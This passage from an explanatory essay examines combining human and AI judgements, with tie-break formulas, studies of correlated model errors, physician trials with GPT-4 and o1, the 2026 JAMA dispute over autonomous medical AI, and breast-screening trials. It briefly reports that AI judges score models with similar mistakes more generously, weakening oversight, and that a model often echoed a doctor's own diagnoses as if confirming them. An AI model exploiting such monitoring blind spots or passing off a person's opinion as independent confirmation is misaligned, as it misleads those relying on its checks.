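People who received advice usually kept their own answer, like the stubborn clinicians in Campagner and colleagues' data. This protected them from the AI's mistakes but also led them to reject two thirds of its corrections. Tie-breakers had no earlier answer to defend, so they sided with a correct AI twice as often. They also rejected its wrong answers much less often, probably because cases that mislead an AI tend to mislead people too. The tie-breaking rule still performed better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements.

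In four of the ten datasets, different people answered with and without advice, so the researchers had to estimate how often advice changed someone's mind, and the percentages are therefore approximate.

The rule needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair, because an advised person works alone. Part of the 4.45-point gain may come from the second person rather than from keeping the answers independent. A fairer test would also let the advised person consult a colleague on disputed cases.

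How well the rule works depends on who breaks the tie. In the five studies where the same people answered with and without advice, the least accurate third were 17 points more accurate under the rule than with advice if someone from the most accurate third broke the tie. If the tie-breaker was also from the least accurate third, the rule left them about a point less accurate than advice did. A hospital could therefore let junior doctors answer first and save its experts for disagreements. But the experts would know that the cases they saw were disputed, which the tie-breakers in these simulations did not, and might judge them differently.

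### When two people should outvote an AI

Always siding with the AI would also have given the right answer in 21 of the 34 disagreements in the table. On these rounded averages, the tie-break rule was therefore about as accurate as the AI alone, at roughly 77%. The rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, but it did not clearly achieve synergy.

On a yes-or-no question, the rule overturns the AI's answer only if both people independently disagree with it. It beats the AI alone if two people who agree are more reliable than the AI. If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability q, and all their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

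p² + 2p(1 − p)q

The first term covers cases where both people are right, so the AI's answer makes no difference. The second covers cases where the two people would disagree, so the AI's answer decides. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the results are:

| Each person's accuracy | Both people right | People split, AI right | Rule's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36.0% | 38.4% | 74.4% |
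| 66.7% | 44.4% | 35.6% | 80.0% |
| 70% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 82.6% |

A person who is right two times in three has 2 to 1 odds of being right. When two such people agree, their combined odds are 4 to 1, which equals the odds for an AI that is right 80% of the time. To improve on the AI, the square of one person's odds must exceed the AI's odds. If the AI is right 90% of the time (9 to 1), each person must be right more than 75% of the time (3 to 1). If the AI is right 99% of the time, each person must be right more than about 91% of the time. People who improve one AI system's decisions may therefore make a more accurate successor's decisions worse.

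Shared human errors raise the requirement further. Suppose that people are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%, but on half of all cases the second person gives the same answer as the first because both rely on the same clue. The rule's accuracy then falls from 82.6% to 76.3%, which is below the AI's. Even if this happens on only just over a fifth of cases, the rule is no more accurate than the AI alone.

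People's errors often overlap. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time. Majority voting raised this to 70.5%, but would have raised it to 75.6% if their errors had been independent. People who had AI help during diagnosis made more varied errors and gained more from voting, so keeping people away from AI is not always the best way to keep their errors different.

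### The tie-break rule against the AI alone

The AI's accuracy varied widely across the ten datasets. The third column below applies the odds rule to each one, assuming independent errors:

| Task | AI alone | Accuracy each person needs to beat it | Rule's gain over advice (points) | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 87% | 72% | 6.7 | 49% |
| Tone of beer reviews | 84% | 70% | 0.3 | 30% |
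| Tone of book reviews | 84% | 70% | 2.2 | 22% |
| Skin cancer, 24 cases | 83% | 69% | 4.7 | 35% |
| Skin cancer, 196 cases | 80% | 67% | 3.3 | 33% |
| Colonoscopy, experts | 79% | 66% | 2.2 | 20% |
| Colonoscopy, non-experts | 79% | 66% | 1.1 | 25% |
| Deepfake videos | 78% | 65% | 4.6 | 42% |
| Rearrest | 67% | 59% | 5.8 | 38% |
| News headlines | 52% | 51% | 3.0 | 48% |

The rule beat advice by the most on the hotel reviews, but it would also have fallen furthest short of the AI there. People were right 51% of the time on these reviews, and the formula gives the rule an accuracy of about 70%, compared with 87% for the AI alone. The researchers note that people could have matched or beaten the rule here by accepting more advice. On the book reviews, people were right 88% of the time, and the formula gives about 95% for the rule, well above the AI's 84%. The true figure is probably a little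 lower if people and the AI found some of the same reviews hard.

More generally, where advised people did worse than the AI alone, the rule narrowed the gap, and where they did better, it widened their lead. The headlines are a special case because the model, ChatGPT 3.5, often answered "unsure" when asked whether a headline was true, and the researchers counted that as wrong. A real system could pass such cases straight to people.

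An earlier paper by much the same team, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), reports less encouraging results. It applied the rule to six datasets: two on skin cancer, two on world events, one on deepfakes and one on rearrest. The rule was 2.3 to 10.4 points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. But it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets, even though the researchers had set the AI's cut-off between "yes" and "no" to suit the rule.

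In five of the six, people's answers were more similar to each other's than to the AI's, so a second person added less than an independent judge would have. In predicting rearrest, the AI was only slightly more accurate than a single person and still beat the rule. The two papers use the same deepfake videos, so their results are not completely independent.

There is therefore a good case for using the rule to replace panels of people, or where the law requires a person to approve each decision. The case for using it to improve on a strong AI depends on having people who are accurate enough and make different mistakes.

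### Could more models replace the people?

A hospital that wants extra opinions could ask more models instead, which would cost less. Zöller and colleagues found that five models together included the correct diagnosis in a list of five more often than any one of them did, but ranked it first only about as often as the best model. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) also compared combined models with individual ones, using 200 cases from the same platform, and found that combining them improved accuracy.

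Combining more models does not always improve accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, and the best single model on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to these shared errors, but weaker models could also have outvoted the best one. Giving more weight to models with better records, as Zöller and colleagues did, might have narrowed the gap.

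*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured shared errors on a larger scale. On one public leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

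Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. They compared each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. Accurate models often agree just because they are usually right. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. They therefore counted only agreement beyond what chance would produce, and treated two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

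Errors in the tests might explain part of this trend. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, for people as well as models, so sharing wrong answers more often than random choice would predict is a low standard. Zöller and colleagues' comparison is more useful here because it includes people. They found that two models share wrong answers more often than a physician and a model do.

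Adding people to an AI can improve its decisions more than adding more accurate models, if the models' answers overlap enough. Suppose again that an AI is right 80% of the time. Adding two people who are each right 70% of the time, with independent errors, raises the accuracy of a majority vote to 82.6%. Adding two models that are each right 80% of the time, but that each independently repeat the first model's answer on a random half of cases, raises it to 82.4%. More overlap between the models would widen this gap, while enough overlap between the people's errors would make the models the better addition.

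Models also resemble one another when there is no single right answer. Kim and colleagues cite Wenger and Kenett, who found that different models' responses to creative tasks are much more similar than different people's. They also cite Wu and colleagues, who found that a model's code varied less than the code it had learned from, even with settings meant to make its output more random.

People may lose some of this advantage if they consult models themselves. Berger and colleagues cite research in which people who used language models produced less varied ideas. Two doctors who ask the same chatbot before giving supposedly independent answers might repeat the same mistake, and the hospital's own AI might make it too.

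Shared errors can matter even if nobody combines the answers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had chosen at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable and rightly rejected. But when one model wrongly rejects an applicant, the others are more likely to make the same mistake.

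The same problem affects developers who use one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the answers of 39 others. The markers gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A person who checks a sample of the marks could catch some of these errors, unless they find the same wrong answers convincing.

### Forecasts of world events

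Forecasting is a natural use for hybrid collectives because many people can estimate the same probability and events later show who was right. Two of the six datasets in *The hybrid confirmation tree* contain such forecasts:

| | Hybrid Forecasting Competition | ForecastBench |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 52 | 422 |
| People | 111 | 500 |
| Human forecasts | 1,055 | 21,302 |
| AI system | Statistical model of past trends | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model |

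In both, the tie-break rule was more accurate than a majority vote of three people and less accurate than the AI alone. In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, people's answers were far more similar to each other's than to the AI's, so the second person added little.

This is a harsh test of human forecasters. The people came from online recruitment sites and Facebook, not from a pool with a record of good forecasts. The researchers also turned every probability above 50% into a "yes", so a forecast of 51% counted the same as one of 99%. Averaging the original probabilities would have preserved these differences and might have produced a better hybrid.

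The ForecastBench comparison may also overstate how well the AI forecasts on its own. Berger and colleagues used a version of Claude labelled "with freeze values", which suggests that it received the latest prediction-market estimates for some questions. If so, the "AI alone" forecasts already drew on the judgement of a human crowd.

An AI system that wins a forecasting tournament, such as the seasonal Metaculus Cup, may still become more accurate when its forecasts are combined with those of the people it beats. Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example of weighted averages, if the crowd's errors are typically twice as large as the AI's and uncorrelated with them, the crowd should get one fifth of the weight. This reduces mean squared error by 20% compared with the AI alone. The crowd should get no weight if the error correlation reaches one half, which could easily happen when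 people and AI systems read the same news.

Researchers can measure this correlation from a tournament's records, but not from its ranking alone. They could use one season's questions to find the best weight for the human crowd when combining its judgements with the AI's, then compare the combination with the AI alone on the next season's questions. They should also test the AI combined with a second AI.

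## Trials with doctors

A doctor who uses AI usually consults a chatbot and then decides for herself, so the result depends on what she asks and how she interprets the reply. Few hospitals combine the doctor's answer with the AI system's by a fixed rule. Between 2023 and 2025, overlapping groups of American researchers ran three randomised trials of doctors consulting chatbots. Each trial also recorded how well the model did alone.

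### Fifty doctors and one chatbot

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six *vignettes*, written descriptions of real patients. All the physicians could use their usual sources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, and a randomly chosen half could also use ChatGPT running GPT-4. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing who had used the chatbot.

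The median score was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8. The researchers also ran GPT-4 on the same cases three times without a physician, and its median score was 92%.

However, GPT-4 scored 92% on its own using prompts that the researchers had refined over several attempts, while the physicians wrote their own. More than half of the physicians used chatbots less than once a month, if at all. Goh and colleagues suggest that some of the 16-point gap may reflect this difference in prompting rather than physicians' refusal to take good advice. Physicians who used chatbots at least monthly did gain more from access to GPT-4, but the trial was too small to rule out chance.

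The scoring may also have favoured the model. Of the 19 points available for each case, 12 were for stating evidence for and against the three diagnoses, and blank answers earned nothing. A model can fill in every box in seconds, but a physician with about ten minutes per case may not write down everything she knows.

### Decisions about treatment

A diagnosis usually has a right answer, but the best next step often depends on the patient. Suppose a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump in a patient's lung. An immediate biopsy may be best if she is unlikely to come back, another kind of scan if she is reluctant to have an invasive procedure, and repeated monitoring if she has only a short time to live. One might expect doctors to have their biggest advantage over AI in decisions like these.

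*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on five such cases, revealing the facts in stages as they might emerge in a hospital. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment for differences between cases and physicians, the gain was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, almost the same as the average for physicians who used it.

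Some of the gain probably came from longer answers. Graders gave points for good suggestions and did not deduct any for bad ones, so writing more could raise a score but not lower it. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain shrank to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time made little difference. A separate check found similar rates of potentially harmful answers in both groups.

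The near tie between GPT-4 alone and the physicians who used it is also imprecise. The researchers had only 25 answers from GPT-4 alone, so its true score could be anywhere from 9 points above the physicians' score to 7 points below it.

### A system built for collaboration

Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, returned to the six diagnostic cases from the first trial, with the same scoring and 70 new physicians. They used a version of GPT-4 that came with detailed instructions for working with a doctor:

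1. The physician and the model each analyse the case.
2. The model sets out where they agree and disagree, and criticises every diagnosis on either list.
3. The physician can question the model before giving a final answer.

Physicians who saw the model's analysis before giving their own scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the model's analysis. Everett and colleagues report the model's own score as 90% in their summary and 87% in their results. Neither group's final score differed from the model's by more than chance could explain.

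The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who later consulted the model, so their rise to 82% includes any gain from a second look at the case. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI would show the size of that gain. The AI-alone score is a fairer comparison than in the first trial because the physicians used the same system with the same instructions.

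The three-point difference in total scores between the two orders could be due to chance. But physicians who saw the model's view first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) than those who answered first on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient. After consulting the model, physicians who answered first improved these parts of their answers in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

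The order also affected the model's answers. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The system instructed the model to form its own view, but the model often failed to do so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had been given them and 3% of the time when it had not. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check her diagnosis may therefore get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent confirmation.

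### What changed between the trials

None of the three trials showed synergy, but physicians using the model came much closer to the model's score in the second and third than in the first. The last row of the table shows how much of the gap between their unaided score and the model's score they closed by using it. Copying all the model's answers would give 100%, and synergy would give more.

| | Diagnosis | Treatment | Collaboration |
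|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Nov–Dec 2023 | Nov 2023–Apr 2024 | Dec 2024–Jan 2025 |
| Physicians who used chatbots weekly | 16% | 24% | 39% |
| Help with the model | None reported | Basic training | Live demonstration and built-in instructions |
| Score without AI | 74% | 35.7% | 75% |
| Score with AI | 76% | 43.0% | 82% or 85% |
| Model alone | 92% | 43.7% | 87% to 90% |
| Share of the gap closed | 11% | 91% | 47% to 83% |

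Everett and colleagues credit the improvement since the first trial to their collaborative design. The model alone scored about the same in both trials, so a better model doesn't explain it. But their physicians were also more used to chatbots, and nobody in their trial used ordinary ChatGPT for comparison. The treatment trial makes their explanation even less certain, because physicians there closed most of the gap with an ordinary chatbot and basic training. The kind of question and how graders marked the answers probably mattered too.

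Physicians can close the gap with the AI just by copying its answers. In these trials they also read the same text as the AI, so measuring the value of information that the AI lacks would require an experiment that varies what people know.

### Radiologists and patient histories

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists judged how likely it was that chest X-rays showed various conditions. The experiment varied whether they saw an AI system's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI system had only the X-ray.

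The history made radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Confident predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy, but uncertain ones reduced it. For example, a radiologist who is nearly sure that a lung is clear may raise her estimate of the chance of disease when the software puts it at 40%, although that figure shows little more than that the software's prediction is uncertain.

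Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who gives each piece of evidence its proper weight. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came from the same image, a mistake called correlation neglect. Just telling them to trust the AI more could therefore make them overconfident.

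The researchers concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, it is usually better to give a case to a radiologist or the AI alone than to a radiologist with AI advice. Radiologists would still take the cases they handle better than the AI.

The benefit from patient histories is good evidence that private information can matter. But the radiologists had this advantage only because that AI system could not read a history. A current model that accepts both images and text can read one, so the radiologists' advantage would then depend on facts missing from the written record.

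Doctors can also pass what they know to the AI, as the radiologists did with the tumour model. Lam and colleagues (2025) reported in the *Lancet Digital Health* that input from physicians improved models' diagnoses.

### Reasoning models

The three chatbot trials all used GPT-4. OpenAI's later o1 models are *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Peter Brodeur and colleagues compared one with hundreds of physicians in a 2026 *Science* study. One experiment used 76 real cases from a Boston emergency department. Using the notes made when patients arrived, o1-preview gave the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, while two experienced doctors did so in 55% and 50%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* The model's lead over the better doctor was about nine patients.

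TechTarget's *AI outperforms docs on clinical reasoning, but not ready for solo work* reports another experiment, in which o1-preview scored 41 points higher on five treatment cases than GPT-4 alone, 41.9 points higher than physicians with GPT-4 and 48.4 points higher than physicians without AI. The differences among those last three scores match those in the 92-physician trial almost exactly, so the physicians' scores very probably come from that trial. If so, o1-preview scored about 85%.

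The doctors who had AI to help them used GPT-4, which scored about half as much as o1-preview on these cases. If they had used o1-preview and again closed 91% of the gap, they would have scored about 80%. If they had closed only 11% of it, as in the first trial, they would have scored about 41%. Brodeur and colleagues did not test doctors using o1-preview, so their results show how much the score for AI alone has risen, but not how well a team could now do.

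They also caution against letting such a model practise alone. They tested only six aspects of clinical reasoning, all through text. Brodeur adds that a model might find the right diagnosis and still recommend unnecessary tests that could harm the patient.

### The dispute of August 2026

In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argued in *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, that keeping a doctor in the loop may soon make care worse. Their essay is titled *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*

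They claim that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at gathering information from patients, diagnosing them, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing chronic disease. They say AI will keep improving, while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Once AI alone is consistently better than a doctor alone, they argue, a doctor who checks its work will tend to reject too many correct answers, because people distrust algorithms and experts distrust them most. They expect AI to be ready to handle some kinds of medical work alone by 2030.

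Their evidence is impressive but uneven. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists several of the studies they cite:

- OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, compared with 15.9% for 20 physicians on a subset of 302.
- A Microsoft system solved about four times as many of 56 difficult cases as physicians did, with tests that cost 19.1% less. The physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.
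- Patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

The Microsoft comparison is weak because doctors normally look things up and ask colleagues. The insulin trial is stronger evidence because it involved real patients, but it tested only one narrow task with a measurable goal.

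Emanuel and colleagues argue that doctors will make AI less accurate. They rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding, mostly from older systems, that teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger than the human. At least 20 of the 106 experiments were medical. They also cite Goh and colleagues' trial, in which the model alone scored 92% and physicians using it scored 76%, the widest gap in the three chatbot trials. In the two later trials, physicians with the model did about as well as the model alone. The evidence is therefore stronger that doctors often add no accuracy on written cases than that they will usually reduce it. Even so, this weakens the case for involving doctors to make decisions more accurate.

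The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, that a few recent studies found doctors equal to AI or better, and that models can fail unpredictably in tests designed to trip them up. It makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors, according to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary for clinicians. The summary adds that a meta-analysis of 83 studies found no clear advantage for AI, but the paper dismissed it because 80 of those studies used older versions of ChatGPT. However, newer models have also replaced several of the systems in the paper's own evidence. Results from older models may underestimate today's AI, and they are just as unreliable for predicting how well doctors would perform with it.

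Two authors stand to gain if autonomous care succeeds. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. That is a reason to check which studies they included, though it doesn't refute their argument. Their main institutional opponents also have a stake, because they represent the profession whose work is in question.

The American Medical Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" and holds that AI should assist physicians rather than replace them. Its chief executive, John Whyte, says physicians have to remain in the loop and doubts that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). The association had just published a framework that assigns physicians lasting responsibility for human connection, clinical judgement and the responsible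 use of technology.

The American College of Physicians similarly recommends limiting AI to a supportive role in clinical decisions (*ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It*). Its newer position paper sets out three ethical guideposts for physicians who use AI: relationality, self-governance and competence (ICT&Health, *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice*, 2026). These positions mainly concern responsibility and the relationship between doctor and patient, so a trial in which AI diagnosed more accurately would not refute them. However, holding to them could then mean accepting less accurate diagnoses.

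Whyte also complains that some of the studies were simulations rather than blinded experiments, according to *American Medical Association Fires Back Against Paper* (Landymore, 2026). A study can be both, as Goh and colleagues' trial was. Its weakness was that nobody in it met a patient, not a lack of blinding, since the graders did not know who had written each answer.

Other doctors accept more of the argument. Vinay Prasad thinks AI could clearly make some medical decisions better than most doctors, and is surprised that anyone disagrees. Robert Wachter, the chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, agrees that AI will often do better when someone gives it a curated set of facts, and that doctors may sometimes get in its way. But in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), he calls the essay too optimistic about technology. He compares doctors to hotel doormen.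 A manager who thinks a doorman only opens doors may replace him with an automatic door, then discover that he also did other things guests valued.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that a redundant doorman doesn't kill anyone, whereas doctors in the United States make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year. This is a good answer if doctors' other contributions are small, or if somebody else could make them without overruling the AI, but nobody has yet measured either.

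### What a written case leaves out

Wachter's most important disagreement with the essay is over where the curated facts come from. When Goh and colleagues prepared their cases, they replaced a technical term for a rash, which would have given the diagnosis away, with a plain description of it as purple, red and lacy. Somebody who examined the patient had already noticed the rash, decided that it mattered and put it into words, so a reader of the case, human or machine, does not need to.

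A vignette leaves out most of the work needed to describe a case. The doctor asks questions, notices when an answer doesn't make sense, presses on the patient's abdomen and decides which tests to order. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that their trial assumed these steps had already been done. They add that the format may favour language models, which have often been trained on similar cases. The format also removes any information that only the doctor would have had. For example, a patient may mention only on the way out that she can't afford the tablets, or that she stopped taking them a month ago.

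Brodeur and colleagues tested a model on real emergency notes, which are messier than vignettes but still contain only what somebody chose to write down. Their experiment therefore measures how well the model reasons from a nurse's observations, and doesn't test whether it could work without the nurse.

A study from Oxford bears on whether an AI system could collect the facts itself. Laypeople received a description of a patient's illness and consulted a chatbot about it. The chatbot's diagnoses were much worse than when it received the written case directly, which Wachter takes as evidence that patients often don't know which details matter. Emanuel and Baker-Butler object that the participants were intermediaries rather than patients. One participant described the worst headache of the patient's life as a "bad headache", which they say somebody in that much pain would not do. The objection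 is fair, but some real patients play down their symptoms too.

Their best example of AI gathering facts is Google's AMIE, which talked to actors playing patients in 159 simulated consultations. Expert physicians judged that it drew out the patient's complaint well 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors. It also did better on past illnesses, family history and medicines. However, both AMIE and the doctors had to communicate by typing, which is unusual for doctors. The actors also worked from scripts, so somebody had already written down the facts that AMIE needed to find.

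Emanuel and Baker-Butler also cite research on 461 online visits. An AI system questioned each patient in a structured chat and recommended treatment, and a doctor with access to its recommendations then saw the patient. Assessors rated the AI's recommendations above the doctors' final ones. This is better evidence than any vignette, because the patients were real and the AI had questioned them. But Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine*, which appears to discuss the same research, notes that the visits mostly concerned simple respiratory and urinary complaints. The AI was not confident enough to recommend anything in 21% of cases, and the assessors were not blinded. The result suggests that software can handle some routine online visits without a doctor's corrections, but it doesn't show what would happen with a patient who needs an examination.

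Even a correct diagnosis may not make the patient better. The patient may be unable to afford the right treatment, for example, or may not want it. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji urges caution because of medicine's long experience with improving the quality of care. He refers to a standard framework that separates a hospital's resources, what its staff do and what happens to its patients. Nearly all the comparisons above measure what staff do. A 2026 trial in Kenya also measured what happened to patients, and found that AI improved diagnoses without significantly reducing treatment failure, according to the Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*.

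A trial with real patients could separate the effect of the doctor's information from the effect of her judgement. Every patient would talk to the AI, and a doctor would then examine them and record her findings. Patients would be randomly assigned to three groups, all with a separate safety check. In the first group, the AI would decide using only its conversation with the patient. In the second, it would also receive the doctor's findings. In the third, the doctor would decide with the AI's advice. If patients did best in the second group, the doctor's findings would have helped them more than having her make the final decision.

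## Studies of AI in real use: breast screening, courts and chess

According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, the strongest evidence that AI helps with image-based medical tasks comes from breast screening and colonoscopy. Researchers have tested AI for both in randomised trials with real patients, rather than with actors or written cases.

### Reading mammograms with AI

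In most European screening programmes, two radiologists read each *mammogram*, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored below 10, about nine tenths of them, and two radiologists read the rest. The radiologists could see the score while reading, and at the end they switched on marks showing suspicious areas.

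*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported what the radiologists found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The interval cancer counts below are calculated from the published rates.

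| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and did 44% fewer readings. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were less common with AI, but this could be due to chance, since the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial still met its main goal of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

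Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because women were assigned to the groups at random, both groups probably had similar numbers of tumours at the start, so most of the extra cancers would have gone unnoticed for at least two years under standard reading. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead some women to be treated for tumours that would never have harmed them. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of early cancer, which is reassuring, but the trial has not shown an effect on deaths.

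MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme can do better with AI and fewer radiologist hours. It can't show what the radiologists add to the AI, because the AI didn't decide alone in any group. Without them, the AI might have found as many cancers, or it might have recalled thousands of healthy women.

A German evaluation of routine screening in 463,094 women has the same gap. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when reading with AI and 5.7 with standard reading. They chose when to use the software. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, warn that the larger and more precise gains come from studies without random assignment, so something other than the AI could explain part of the difference.

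### Adding a radiologist to the software

An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include reading by AI alone. Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, had two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of 55,581 women without seeing each other's answers. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. The researchers could then work out what would have happened with different sets of first readers:

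| First readers | Mammograms flagged | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The AI and one radiologist together found 15 more cancers than the AI alone, so radiologists and the AI miss different tumours. But they also recalled 680 more women who turned out not to have cancer, about 45 for every extra cancer found. Two radiologists with the AI found 19 more cancers than two radiologists alone and recalled 68 more women without cancer, fewer than four for every extra cancer found.

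Whether the radiologist and the AI achieved synergy depends on how many needless recalls are acceptable for each extra cancer found. The comparison also omits the AI working alone at a lower threshold, which would make it flag more mammograms. If the AI alone had flagged 4,972 mammograms, as many as it did together with a radiologist, it might have found some or all of those 15 cancers.

The label "AI alone" in the third row also overstates the AI's independence. Radiologists still discussed the 3,162 mammograms that the AI flagged, and they dismissed 2,301 of them. Without that discussion, nearly four times as many women would have faced further tests. The radiologists could also use each woman's medical history in the discussion. Dembrower and colleagues think that an AI should take account of earlier mammograms, current symptoms and previous illness before it is used to read mammograms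 alone.

The discussion probably both hurt and helped the AI in the comparison. Radiologists knew when two colleagues had seen nothing wrong, and this seems to have made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags. But a colleague had also flagged 227 of the AI's 246 cancers, and the AI would lose that support if it were the only first reader.

Later studies have given AI more of the work. In the Spanish trial *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), software cleared low-risk scans with no radiologist involved, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The same 31,301 women also had standard double reading. Compared with this, the AI strategy cut radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. However, it recalled 14.8% more women, which failed the standard the researchers had set. On this evidence,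 a screening programme can stop having radiologists read low-risk scans without finding fewer cancers overall.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's system with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 mammograms from the British health service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers and the radiologist 43.7%. Both figures look low because the researchers included cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI also flagged about 57 of every 1,000 healthy women, and the radiologist 48. This analysis used old mammograms. When the researchers ran the system on new mammograms at 12 sites, the scans differed enough from the old ones that they had to reset the system's threshold.

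Ciurescu and colleagues conclude that AI should be a second reader or sort the scans, not replace the radiologist. Their main evidence is that accuracy varied too much between studies for a new programme to rely on the average. This is a good reason for people to test the software locally and keep checking it, but a weaker reason for a person to read every mammogram, since checking a sample could reveal the same problem.

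### Outcomes that nobody sees

The women whose mammograms the radiologists dismissed had no biopsy, so Dembrower and colleagues could not tell how many of them had cancer. This problem is more serious in courts.

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial. Many courts give the judge a risk score based on things like the defendant's age and criminal record. The court finds out whether released defendants miss a hearing or get arrested again, but it never learns what jailed defendants would have done if released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*, because the judge's decision determines which cases have a known outcome.

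Outcomes of released defendants with the same score can't reliably fill the gap, because the judge may have jailed someone for a reason the score doesn't reflect. A man jailed for threatening a witness in the courtroom, for example, is probably more dangerous than released defendants with his score. Using their outcomes for him would assume from the start that the judge knew nothing useful beyond the score.

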